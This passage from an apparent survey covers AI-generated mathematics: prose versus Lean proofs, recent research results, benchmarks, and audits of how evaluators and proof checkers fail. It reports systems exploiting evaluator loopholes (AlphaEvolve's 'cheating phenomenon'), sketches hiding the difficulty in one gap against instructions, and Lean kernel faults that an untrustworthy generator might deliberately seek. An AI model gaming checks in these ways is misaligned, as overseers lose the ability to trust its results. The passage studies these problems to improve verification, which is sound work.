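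Shrinking the grid gives more pairs at distance 1. In a grid of whole-number points, a typical point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Dividing every coordinate by √65 turns those distances into 1, so a large grid of n points has about 8n such pairs. Other numbers give still more pairs per point, but the gain grows so slowly that Erdős expected the total to be n raised to an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows.

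The model's proof shows that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, multiplying the number of points by 10^100 multiplies the guaranteed number of pairs per point by about 25. The square grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with number systems that have richer symmetries, and uses results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

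OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search through proof strategies. External mathematicians checked the proof, found it completely valid, and wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They and OpenAI's researchers also improved the proof significantly. One contributor, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. Checking a prose proof can therefore require specialist knowledge that even a leading mathematician lacks.

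The success could be due to a stronger model and have little to do with prose. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides some evidence against this. Its multi-agent system writes prose and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model as AlphaProof Nexus. Without internet access, the system produced a 22-page draft that contains the central ideas of OpenAI's disproof. It worked in 15 rounds, passing partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. However, the researchers chose a problem that they already knew an AI system could solve, and a draft with the right ideas is not yet a checked proof.

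### Hundreds of prose results

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten more open problems, in subjects from sphere packing to quantum complexity. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, generated the arguments. OpenAI estimates that the tokens used to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, an average of about $200 per solution.

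In October, the company released far more results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, with the average result using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family corresponds to one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%. This is a rough estimate because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant.

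Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI concedes that the others could contain errors. It told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and that expert review of major results can take months or years.

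### The sequence conjectures

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave general language models the same 492 sequence conjectures, stated in Lean, that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted. Each model could spend up to $50 per conjecture and had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It had a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported its remaining budget, and it could use Lean, Mathlib and ordinary mathematical software.

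| System | Share of the 492 conjectures settled |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% (147 conjectures) |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% (44 conjectures) |

Each settled conjecture cost the general models $6 to $10 on average, compared with roughly $10 for Nexus. These averages exclude failed runs. If every failed run of Claude Opus 4.8 had used its full $50, the total would be about $18,700, or $127 per settled conjecture.

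Adamczewski also tested a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 per conjecture, and Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of them. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, and neither did a more elaborate agent that could delegate work and keep notes.

Adamczewski sees the result as an instance of the bitter lesson, because simple tools did better than a search procedure designed for the problem. But the general models also had the advantage of being newer, with Gemini 3.1 Pro released in February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. The Nexus count also includes only statements that people had reviewed. Nobody has reviewed all 147 others, and Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, warns that some of the cheapest successes may rest on mistranslated statements.

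General models overtook a specialised system on the test. Every system had to answer in Lean, so the test does not measure what is lost by requiring a formal format.

One of the successes shows the extra work that Lean can require. Zhi-Wei Sun had conjectured that 1, 4 and 6 are the only numbers that can be written in exactly one way as π(k(k+1)) + π(m(m+1)/2), where π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and k and m are positive whole numbers. A model found that 51,156 can also be written in only one way, as 58 + 51,098. An ordinary program could confirm this by listing primes and counting, but the Lean proof also had to establish that its method of listing primes was correct. The run cost $41, part of which was spent finding the counterexample.

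*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a harder test in Lean, with 68 open conjectures and a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other leading models settled none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but that run did not count because a pricing error let it cost $405.

Three of the Erdős problems that an internal version of Astra had resolved in August were solved in prose. OpenAI selected its August results from successes, while *FrontierMath Erdős* counts every attempt, so comparing the two does not show that the same model does better in prose. A fair comparison would give one model the same open problems and the same budget in both formats, and have experts grade all the prose proofs.

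### Has prose overtaken formal search?

The main argument for prose is the recent trend in results. Formal systems led at the 2024 IMO, general models writing prose passed that score a year later, and the most prominent AI result of May 2026 was a prose proof. Models have far more mathematical prose than Lean code to learn from, and when writing prose they can use concepts that Mathlib does not contain. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* calls OpenAI's prose results more impressive in some ways, because the model had to keep a long argument correct without a compiler to check each step.

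The evidence is less one-sided than the headlines suggest. Aristotle matched the prose systems in 2025, and the research results come from different models working on different problems. The Decoder cites Terence Tao's estimate that AI systems succeed on only one or two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones, which is close to Nexus's rate of 2.5%. The October manuscripts suggest that prose systems have since moved well ahead, but that conclusion depends on how many of the manuscripts hold up under review.

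Defenders of formal search reply that proofs must be checked as well as found. Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that prose proofs from language models contain subtle errors that take expensive expert review to find. An error in an unreviewed step can also spread to everything that depends on it, which limits how complex a task people can delegate.

To estimate how much early checking could help, suppose a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Without a checker, about 13% of its complete proofs will be correct, and the model can't identify which ones. If a checker tests each step and the model retries those that fail, the model needs about 202 attempts at single steps to finish a correct proof. Real models can reread their own prose and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual advantage of checking is smaller.

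Lean also makes an incomplete proof more useful, because experts can examine only the gaps. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of prose proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Reviewing one important disproof is manageable, but reviewing hundreds of manuscripts in specialised fields could take longer than producing them.

Formal proofs still leave work for people. According to Axiom Math, five leading journals have accepted proofs from its Lean prover (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Mathematicians wrote the accompanying articles, which explain the proofs to other researchers. A checker can verify that each step follows, but referees must still judge whether the result is interesting and what it means.

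### Formalizing a finished proof

A system can also find a proof in prose and then translate it into Lean. OpenAI did this with its ten August results. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalized each argument. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry" and accompany a 249-page manuscript. Individual papers now do this too. For *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026), a paper on sets of points with no unit distances, Claude wrote the manuscript and formalized it in Lean, and a GPT model audited the manuscript.

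*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that takes a research paper and returns Lean code. Theo first defines any concepts that Mathlib lacks and tests each definition by trying to prove familiar facts about it, such as that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. If Theo cannot prove these facts, the definition may be wrong. Theo then works on the proof in prose, using a critic that generates questions about each gap, before breaking the proof into lemmas and translating them into Lean.

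Theo proved all 32 problems in a random sample from the Putnam contest, at an average cost of about $5 each. This cost covers both finding the prose proof and formalizing it, since the researchers supplied only the formal statements. They used a $200 software subscription, so the cost could be higher at ordinary usage prices. Theo's true success rate on such problems is probably at least 91%, since at that rate it would solve all 32 only about 5% of the time.

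Lean proofs of contest problems can be long. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists a 652-line proof of the first problem that took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens to produce. The time and token figures cover the whole search, so they do not show how much of the time was spent on Lean. The company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other 4 over the following days.

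### Gaps in the library

Research proofs often rely on theorems that nobody has yet put into Mathlib. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a failed attempt to formalize the unit-distance disproof, which needs extensive algebraic number theory that Mathlib almost entirely lacks. The system could leave gaps marked "sorry" but could not assume known theorems as axioms. It used a dummy record in place of a number field and filled the key step with placeholder values. The code compiled but proved nothing about actual number fields, and the run stalled when later steps needed their properties.

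Theo succeeded with the same disproof by accepting well-known theorems as axioms. Peer review is similar, since referees check a paper's own argument and usually trust the results it cites. The Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows if the accepted theorems are true and the axioms state them correctly, which people still have to check. Other researchers can later remove an axiom by formalizing a proof of the theorem.

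Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo on seven research papers, five from a leading computer science conference and two from OpenAI. Two of the conference papers needed no extra axioms, because Theo also proved the earlier results they cited. It also found a gap in another paper's published proof, so formalization can be useful even after experts have reviewed an argument.

### How cheap the last step is

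If a proof is formalized after it is found, the model can search for ideas in prose and use part of the budget for Lean at the end. If success in prose rose with spending as it did on the sequence conjectures, reserving half of the budget for formalization would lower the success rate by only about three percentage points, and reserving nine-tenths would lower it by about ten. The drop would therefore be modest even if formalizing a proof cost several times as much as finding it.

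This estimate assumes that every correct prose proof can be formalized if the system spends enough. The Putnam results support this for problems in standard mathematics, where $5 covered both stages. Published costs are less complete for research mathematics. OpenAI gave a price for finding its August results but not for formalizing them, and someone may have to build much of a field in Lean before starting to formalize a proof.

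The October release suggests that formalization is not yet a routine last step for every result. OpenAI published many manuscripts without Lean proofs and promised to add more formalizations as they became available. Some of these manuscripts may need only more computing time to formalize, while others may need definitions that Mathlib lacks or may contain errors that prevent any formal proof. Counting the correct manuscripts that OpenAI tries and fails to formalize would directly measure how much correct research mathematics a Lean requirement would exclude.

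## Audits of evaluators: what a passed check certifies

Every result so far depends on an evaluator's verdict. If an evaluator gives an artifact a higher score than it deserves, the format cost N − E looks smaller than it is. A large search is also likely to find any fault in the evaluator that inflates scores.

### Loopholes in exact scores

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a condition such as positivity at only a limited number of points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. Others arose because the setup relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

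Suppose the task is to find the smallest number c for which x² − 3x + c is never negative between x = 0 and x = 3. The expression is lowest at x = 1.5, where it equals c − 2.25, so the correct answer is 2.25. An evaluator that tests only x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gets the values c, c − 2, c − 2 and c. It therefore accepts c = 2, which scores better than 2.25 because it is smaller, even though it makes the expression −0.25 at x = 1.5.

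A finer grid reduces the error but does not remove it. A grid with a spacing of 0.2 includes 1.4 and 1.6 but not 1.5, so the evaluator accepts c = 2.24. A search over more flexible functions may find one that dips well below zero between the points of any fixed grid.

Interval arithmetic closes this gap by calculating with ranges instead of single values. When x is between 1.50 and 1.51, x² is at least 2.25 and 3x is at most 4.53, so x² − 3x + 2.3 is at least 0.02. The same calculation on all 300 intervals of length 0.01 proves that c = 2.3 works, provided the computer rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The method cannot confirm a false claim, but it can fail to confirm a true one, as it does for c = 2.25, where the expression touches zero. Exact algebra settles that case, because the expression equals (x − 1.5)², which is never negative.

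Evaluators can also fail to recognise correct answers. Adamczewski gives the example of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of 50 unsolved problems, each with its own hand-written evaluator. Two problems were removed from the set in July 2026 because their evaluators could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

### Exact scoring of error-correcting codes

Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, describe LinCodeEvolve, a code evolution system with an exact evaluator. It searches for binary linear codes, which are sets of strings of zeros and ones that a receiver can still tell apart after some digits have flipped. The minimum distance of a code is the smallest number of positions in which two of its strings differ. If a code has a minimum distance of 77, a receiver can correct any 38 flipped digits.

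One of the codes the system found has about 2.1 million strings of length 200 and a minimum distance of 77. In a linear code, the minimum distance equals the smallest number of ones in any string except the all-zero string. If only one nonzero string had fewer than 77 ones, a test of 100,000 strings chosen at random from the code would miss it about 95% of the time. As Seddas and colleagues point out, failing to find such a string does not show that none exists. Their evaluator therefore checks every string, which takes seconds, while the language model takes minutes to write each program.

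Minimum distance is a whole number, so many codes tie. LinCodeEvolve breaks ties by counting the strings with the fewest ones and preferring codes that have fewer of them. This count is also exact, so it guides the search more finely without an approximate score. Georgiev and colleagues searched for cylinders that all touch one another, and got better results from a continuous score based on distances than from counting the cylinders that touched. But cylinders can score well by coming very close without touching, so the final arrangement still needs an exact check.

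Even an exact evaluator can give a good score to a program that achieves nothing. In LinCodeEvolve, the language model often returned the starting code unchanged, which was a valid answer with a respectable score. The system therefore detects copies and stores only one program for each distinct code. It also records the results that a program reports for itself but never uses them in the score. The search produced seven record codes, and standard modifications of them improved 22 entries in the reference tables. The maintainer of the tables has checked the results.

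### From tested sizes to all sizes

In generalizer mode, an exact score covers only the sizes the evaluator tests. Georgiev and colleagues applied stricter checks to Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In their version, the points lie on a grid with coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and lines wrap around at the edges.

AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Gemini Deep Think then derived a formula for the number of points in it, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8. For p = 5 the formula gives 53, which matches a direct count. The researchers compared such formulas with the true sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in Deep Think's proofs. For complete certainty, they had AlphaProof translate one proof into Lean.

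Neither check worked in four dimensions. Deep Think's formula was only approximate, so it gave no exact sizes to compare with the true ones. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

### Scores that depend on luck

Gideoni and colleagues studied noisy scores by evolving scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times and combine its replies. They compared two code evolution systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, with random sampling, their simplest baseline. The scaffolds answered questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Each search chose its best scaffold from three runs on the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested that scaffold on the 2025 questions.

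All the chosen scaffolds lost more than 10 percentage points on the new questions. They also did worse than majority voting, a hand-made scaffold that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting lost about 5 points. Nobody had chosen it for its 2024 score, so its loss is a rough measure of how much harder the 2025 questions were.

Much of the remaining loss could come from selecting a scaffold that scored well by luck. The study's figures imply that a score based on three runs typically varies by about 2.2 points from one set of runs to the next. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the highest of their 50 scores would exceed their true performance by about 5 points on average.

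The researchers also ran the chosen scaffolds ten times, and the scaffolds' scores on the 2024 questions fell. Random sampling had appeared to be the best search method after three runs, but after ten it had no clear advantage over ShinkaEvolve, whose scaffold had a 49% chance of beating random sampling's in a single comparison.

Running every scaffold more often would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the typical variation to half a point would take more than 60 runs per question, over 20 times the usual cost. They recommend an evaluation cascade, which spends the extra runs on promising candidates, much as AlphaEvolve's staged tests do. For example, running 50 scaffolds three times each and the best ten another ten times takes 250 runs, while running all 50 ten times takes 500.

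Gideoni and colleagues also warn against ranking scaffolds by their average score. A scaffold that scores 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the other averages 20.8%, so it would rank above one that always scores 20%, despite doing worse in nine runs out of ten. They instead estimate the chance that one run of a scaffold beats a run of each alternative. Using this measure and a cascade improved random sampling, but the scaffold it found was only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which is a very simple method.

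Repeated runs reduce the error from variation in the model's answers but not the error from having few questions, and each year's AIME has only 30. By the margin-of-error formula given earlier, a score on 30 questions could differ from the true average on similar questions by up to 25 points, even for a single scaffold that nobody had selected for its high score.

### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

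A proof checker's verdict has no such margin, but it applies only to the formal statement. A misformalization is a formal statement that does not match the intended meaning of the original problem. It can come from a translation error or from ambiguity in the problem.

Erdős problem 125 and the first part of problem 741 both concern the "density" of a set, a word with several meanings. For example, the numbers whose first digit is 1 make up one ninth of the numbers up to 999 and about five ninths of those up to 1,999, and their share keeps swinging between these levels. The set's lower density is one ninth and its upper density is five ninths. It has no natural density, because that requires the share to settle at a single value. Whether the set has positive density therefore depends on the definition.

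AlphaProof Nexus first settled versions of Erdős problems 125 and 741 that used natural density. Those proofs helped people notice that the problems were ambiguous. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, the wording was then changed to lower density for problem 125 and upper density for problem 741. The system settled the corrected versions too.

In another case, the system solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for real-valued functions. Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. A numerical calculation suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and Nexus proved that the counterexample works.

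Some of the sequence conjectures were mistranslated into formal statements. After Adamczewski announced his results on a mailing list, Antti Karttunen objected that the claimed disproof for sequence A379240 was "certainly false" because it confused two other sequences. Adamczewski replied that the formal statement was wrong. Another conjecture was that a certain sequence has a value for every positive whole number, but the Lean version also covered 0, and a model disproved that version by choosing 0. According to the AI-written explanation of the proof, this left the original conjecture open.

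Misformalized statements can be more common among the problems a search solves than in the full set, because a wrong statement is often easier to settle. For example, if 25 of the 492 statements (about 5%) were wrong and Claude Opus 4.8 settled 22 of them, those 22 would make up 15% of its 147 successes. The true numbers are unknown.

### Guards against misformalization

Tsoukalas and colleagues required Nexus to prove test lemmas before it attempted a sequence conjecture. These lemmas state that the formal definition gives the sequence's first few known terms. For example, the first prime number is 2, but a definition that starts counting from 0 would make 2 term 0 and 3 term 1. A test lemma stating that term 1 is 2 would then be false, which would reveal the mistake.

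Test lemmas check the definition of a sequence but not the conjecture about it. In the example with 0, every listed term could be right while the conjecture covered the wrong range of numbers. Test lemmas can also miss a wrong definition that gives the correct first few terms.

People can catch more of these errors by comparing the formal statement with the original. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted 44 sequence results after a manual review found them correctly formalized and previously unproven. Adamczewski describes this review as finding no misformalizations. But the count would be the same if the reviewers had discarded other proofs, so it does not establish how often the translations were wrong.

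A very low cost is another warning sign. Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5, and the two disputed disproofs each cost about $1 or less. He expects integer sequences to be relatively safe because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Statements in other fields can depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions, and anyone checking the translation has to understand each one.

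### Proof sketches that leave out the proof

If a Lean file compiles with gaps (marked "sorry"), this shows only that the theorem would follow if the gaps were filled. The failed Nexus sketches described earlier did compile, but many left the whole difficulty in one gap. The model had instructions not to use a single "sorry" for several steps of reasoning, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that such instructions did not prevent this.

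Other sketches relied on results that the model had invented. Nexus does not accept a proof with such gaps, but a system such as Theo accepts well-known theorems as axioms. There, an invented theorem could support a proof that Lean accepts if nobody compared the axioms with the literature.

### What Lean users have to trust

Someone who relies on a finished Lean proof trusts the formal statement, the axioms and the kernel. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection.

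A submitted file could make a hard conjecture trivial by adding axioms or changing a definition. Adamczewski used SafeVerify, which compares the statement and definitions with a trusted copy, allows only the three standard axioms, and rechecks every step with the kernel. Lean files can run other code while they compile, so he compiled and scored each submission in separate containers with no network access. This protects the result from tampering, but people must then also trust SafeVerify and the containers.

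Adamczewski then rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, a newer checker. It rejected the solutions to five conjectures because the conjectures' Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. Changing the checker therefore changed the verdict on seven conjectures but lowered the total only from 147 to 144.

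### False proofs that Lean accepted

In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several soundness faults in Lean's kernel, which let it accept proofs of false statements. One such fault is enough to prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

The clearest case concerns the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the Lean developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" but relied on a fault in how the kernel handled certain data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The developers released a fix within an hour.

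According to the Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July, this fault could also cause Comparator to accept an invalid proof. People can guard against such faults by running the proof through nanoda, a separate implementation of Lean's rules. Nanoda did not have this fault, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. The developers had only recently fixed the fault in nanoda.

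The table lists this fault and three others, using details from Lean's release notes of 22 July and 21 August 2026.

| Date of fix | Role of AI | Result of the additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find the fault | Comparator was unaffected |
| 28 July | AI helped to produce the Collatz "disproof" | Comparator was vulnerable, and nanoda had a different fault |
| 21 August, stored comparisons | OpenAI's internal models helped to find the fault, and an agent wrote two false proofs | nanoda rejected both |
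| 21 August, identifying propositions | OpenAI's internal models generated a false proof | nanoda also accepted a false proof |

The last fault shows that a second checker is not fully independent, because two teams that implement the same rules can make the same mistake. The developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have this fault. In the August release, they also added a check on some of the rules that the kernel generates and had previously accepted without testing.

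False proofs can also come from faults outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company had found the cause, a fault in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string.

These false proofs relied on unusual code, and none of the faults is known to have affected the research results described earlier. The solutions rejected in Adamczewski's recheck had defective statements, so for ordinary proof search, concern about poor translation is better supported than concern about kernel faults. Kernel faults matter more when the generator may be untrustworthy, as in the proposals for guaranteed safe AI. Such a generator might search for faults deliberately, and the summer's discoveries suggest that current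 models can help find them.

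## Case reports on whether people can read the results

An artifact can be explicit and still be hard to understand. A person might understand the final object, the program that made it, or the reason it works, and any one of these can be clear while the others are not. For example, FunSearch's starting program for cap sets returns, in two dimensions, the four points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The object is easy to picture and the program is easy to follow, but neither shows why the set contains no line. In each coordinate, the entries of three points on a line add up to a multiple of 3. Three entries that are each 0 or 1 can do this only if they are all equal, so the three points would have to be the same point.

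### The symmetry in FunSearch's program

The program that first improved the bound on cap set capacity scores vectors with 12 entries. It compares each entry with the ones four and eight places before it, wrapping around to the end where necessary. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that this divides the entries into four groups of three (positions 0, 4 and 8; positions 1, 5 and 9; and so on). This led them to examine the set the program had built, and they found that rotating the three entries within any group leaves the whole set unchanged. They then got better bounds by searching only sets with this symmetry.

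Symmetric solutions are rare, but FunSearch tended to find them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this is because symmetric solutions have short descriptions and language models tend to write code like people's. The model probably did not recall the symmetry from the literature. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, says that the models they used had no advanced knowledge of the problem and that the method's success surprised him.

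The 512-point cap set is only partly understood. The program that generates it adjusts a vector's score when entries at mirrored positions match. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the program by hand into a recipe that combines four groups of 128 vectors. One group contains the vectors that have no zeros and in which at least two of three mirrored pairs match. The other three groups depend on lists of permitted positions, which are simply written out in the recipe. The researchers claim "a degree of understanding" of the set and note that it resembles the Hill cap, the largest possible cap in dimension 6.

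### Packing rules that experts struggled to follow

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wrote that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez tested this claim on the packing rules in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025). They call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently.

Researchers could explain one rule that FunSearch evolved for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. It consists of 11 conditions on the space that an item would leave in a bin, several of which never affect the outcome. In effect, the rule puts an item in a bin where it would leave at most 7 units. If there is none, it uses the first bin where the item would leave more than 21. No item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 units, for example, could never be filled. The rule avoids such gaps and leaves room for a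 tighter fit later. This helps only if many more items are coming, and with fewer than 90 items best fit does better.

FunSearch's bin-packing rule for Weibull-distributed item sizes is only a few lines long but hard to understand. It scores each bin with a three-part formula, then subtracts the neighbouring bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the rule's behaviour from the code, so they compared its decisions item by item with those of worst fit, which chooses the emptiest bin. The FunSearch rule usually opened a new bin when worst fit would have left less than about 20 units of space, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They conclude that a black-box algorithm would have needed the same kind of analysis.

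They then wrote a simpler rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. It puts an item in the fullest bin if that would leave at most about *a* units free there. Otherwise it uses a bin where the item would leave at least *b* units free, or opens a new bin if there is none. The table gives the average reduction in the number of bins used.

| Item sizes | Thresholds a and b | Compared with best fit | Compared with FunSearch's rule |
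|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | 5 and 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% |
| Weibull | 1 and 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% |

A readable rule did slightly better than FunSearch's complex rules, so their complexity was unnecessary. Choosing the thresholds for each type of item took a few minutes on a laptop. But Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that it may have helped to know in advance, from FunSearch, that a rule better than best fit existed.

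### Kakeya sets: a readable construction

A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction as a formula for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The main part consists of the points (x, y, z) for which both of these expressions are squares modulo p, with g = (p − 1)/4:

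y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g

On a line where y and z change at constant rates as x increases, each expression has the form x² + kx + m. The direction of the line determines k in each expression, but we can choose the line's starting point so that m = k²/4 in both. Each expression then equals (x + k/2)², a square for every x, so the whole line lies in the set. Two smaller pieces, both in the slice where x = 0, contain lines in the remaining directions.

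The size is also easy to estimate. About half of the numbers modulo p are squares, so about a quarter of the p³ points satisfy both conditions. For p = 5, the slice x = 0 has 17 points and the other four slices have 9 each, for a total of 53 out of 125.

Finding an exact formula for every p requires a longer count of the overlaps between the pieces. Deep Think's proofs of such formulas were long but used fairly elementary number theory, which is why AlphaProof could formalize one.

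In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which are cubic curves whose number of points modulo p varies irregularly. This is why the size formula is only approximate and why people had to check the proof by hand, as they also did in dimension 5. The construction was still explicit, but the number theory made it harder to verify why it works.

Reading the four-dimensional construction also showed that, apart from a three-dimensional part of the space, it matched a published construction exactly after simple changes of variable. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper. In dimensions 3, 4 and 5, the two largest terms in the construction's size equal those already known. The improvements are in smaller terms, which the earlier paper did not focus on.

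### Nikodym sets: a better construction by hand

In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid, whether or not it is in the set, lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction started with all q³ points, where q is prime, and removed eight surfaces of about q² points each. *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes how this led to a better construction.

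Deep Think generated an argument for removing more surfaces of the same general kind. It estimated that a typical line misses each complicated surface with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. This suggested removing about 2 log q surfaces, where log is the natural logarithm, but the output included a statement that the argument was not rigorous. Readers saw that removing points at random would save as much, and that this would be easy to prove.

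They also noticed that simpler surfaces should work better. A typical line misses a quadratic surface, such as a sphere, about half the time, so it would miss 20 of them about once in a million cases. With complicated surfaces, the chance would be that low after only 14. One could therefore remove more quadratic surfaces and still have enough intact lines.

Deep Think found a flaw in this plan. Most lines that meet a quadratic surface once meet it a second time, so a removed point would have very few usable lines through it. Tao put some randomly chosen points back, an idea that did not come from an AI system. He then proved that the resulting construction works.

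| Construction in three dimensions | Points saved, as a multiple of q² log q | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random points | 2 | proved |
| Remove quadratic surfaces and restore some points | 2.44 | proved by Tao |
| Best saving suggested for quadratic surfaces | 2.89 | conjecture |

AlphaEvolve contributed an object that experts could understand well enough to change. Deep Think's analysis and people's corrections to it explained the improvement, and people wrote the final proof entirely by hand. An unreadable list of points would have been a much less useful starting point.

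People can read a construction without recognising it as a case of a known one. In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a Nikodym set, Deep Think verified it, and Tao wrote his own proof. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer then pointed out that the set was a special case of a known construction.

### Studying the object instead of the search program

The programs AlphaEvolve writes in search mode are hard to interpret, but the objects they find can be informative. The objects they found for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, a related question about sums of numbers, inspired another paper by Tao.

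Baek, Won and Kim (2026), in *Researcher-in-the-loop evolutionary discovery of entanglement-assisted quantum code families*, give a detailed example from outside Google. They used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect quantum information during transmission. The sender and receiver of such a code share pairs of entangled particles in advance. Three of the codes they found had these properties:

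| Length | Distance (higher protects better) | Shared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 | 10 | 8 |

The distance is always one less than the length, and the number of shared pairs is three less. Claude Fable 5 identified this pattern and, at the researchers' direction, analysed the matrices that define the codes. It drafted a general construction and a proof, which the researchers revised and checked. The result covers infinitely many lengths, and Lean confirms the algebraic core of the proof. The search programs contained many settings unrelated to the theorem, such as a limit of 1,500 failed moves before restarting.

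The history of a search is harder to read than its result. *Evolving local corrections for global constructions in combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) reports AlphaEvolve runs that each lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates. Bérczi followed the runs by reading summaries written by Gemini, which helped him spot dead ends and mistakes in the scoring. No evaluator checks whether such summaries are accurate, and he based his mathematical conclusions on separate analysis. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays the population of programs, explains individual ones and lets users merge or ban them. Such tools make a search easier to follow, but the final program may still be complicated.

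### What DataDIVER's programs suggested about learning

Kasenberg and colleagues used DataDIVER's shorter programs to form new hypotheses about how people and animals learn. In the four-option human task, the programs suggested that people remember only the latest reward from the option they chose, while the values of the other options drift towards a running average of recent rewards.

Suppose someone chooses option A twice and receives 90 points and then 50. The value of A is now 50, and the earlier 90 affects only the average, which raises the values of the other options. A high reward two choices ago should therefore make the person more likely to switch. A standard learning model predicts the opposite, because the 90 would still contribute to A's value. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

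Two programs also suggested that a single different choice can end the habit of repeating a choice, even after a long run of repeats, and the data supported this. But these checks used data from the same experiments, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

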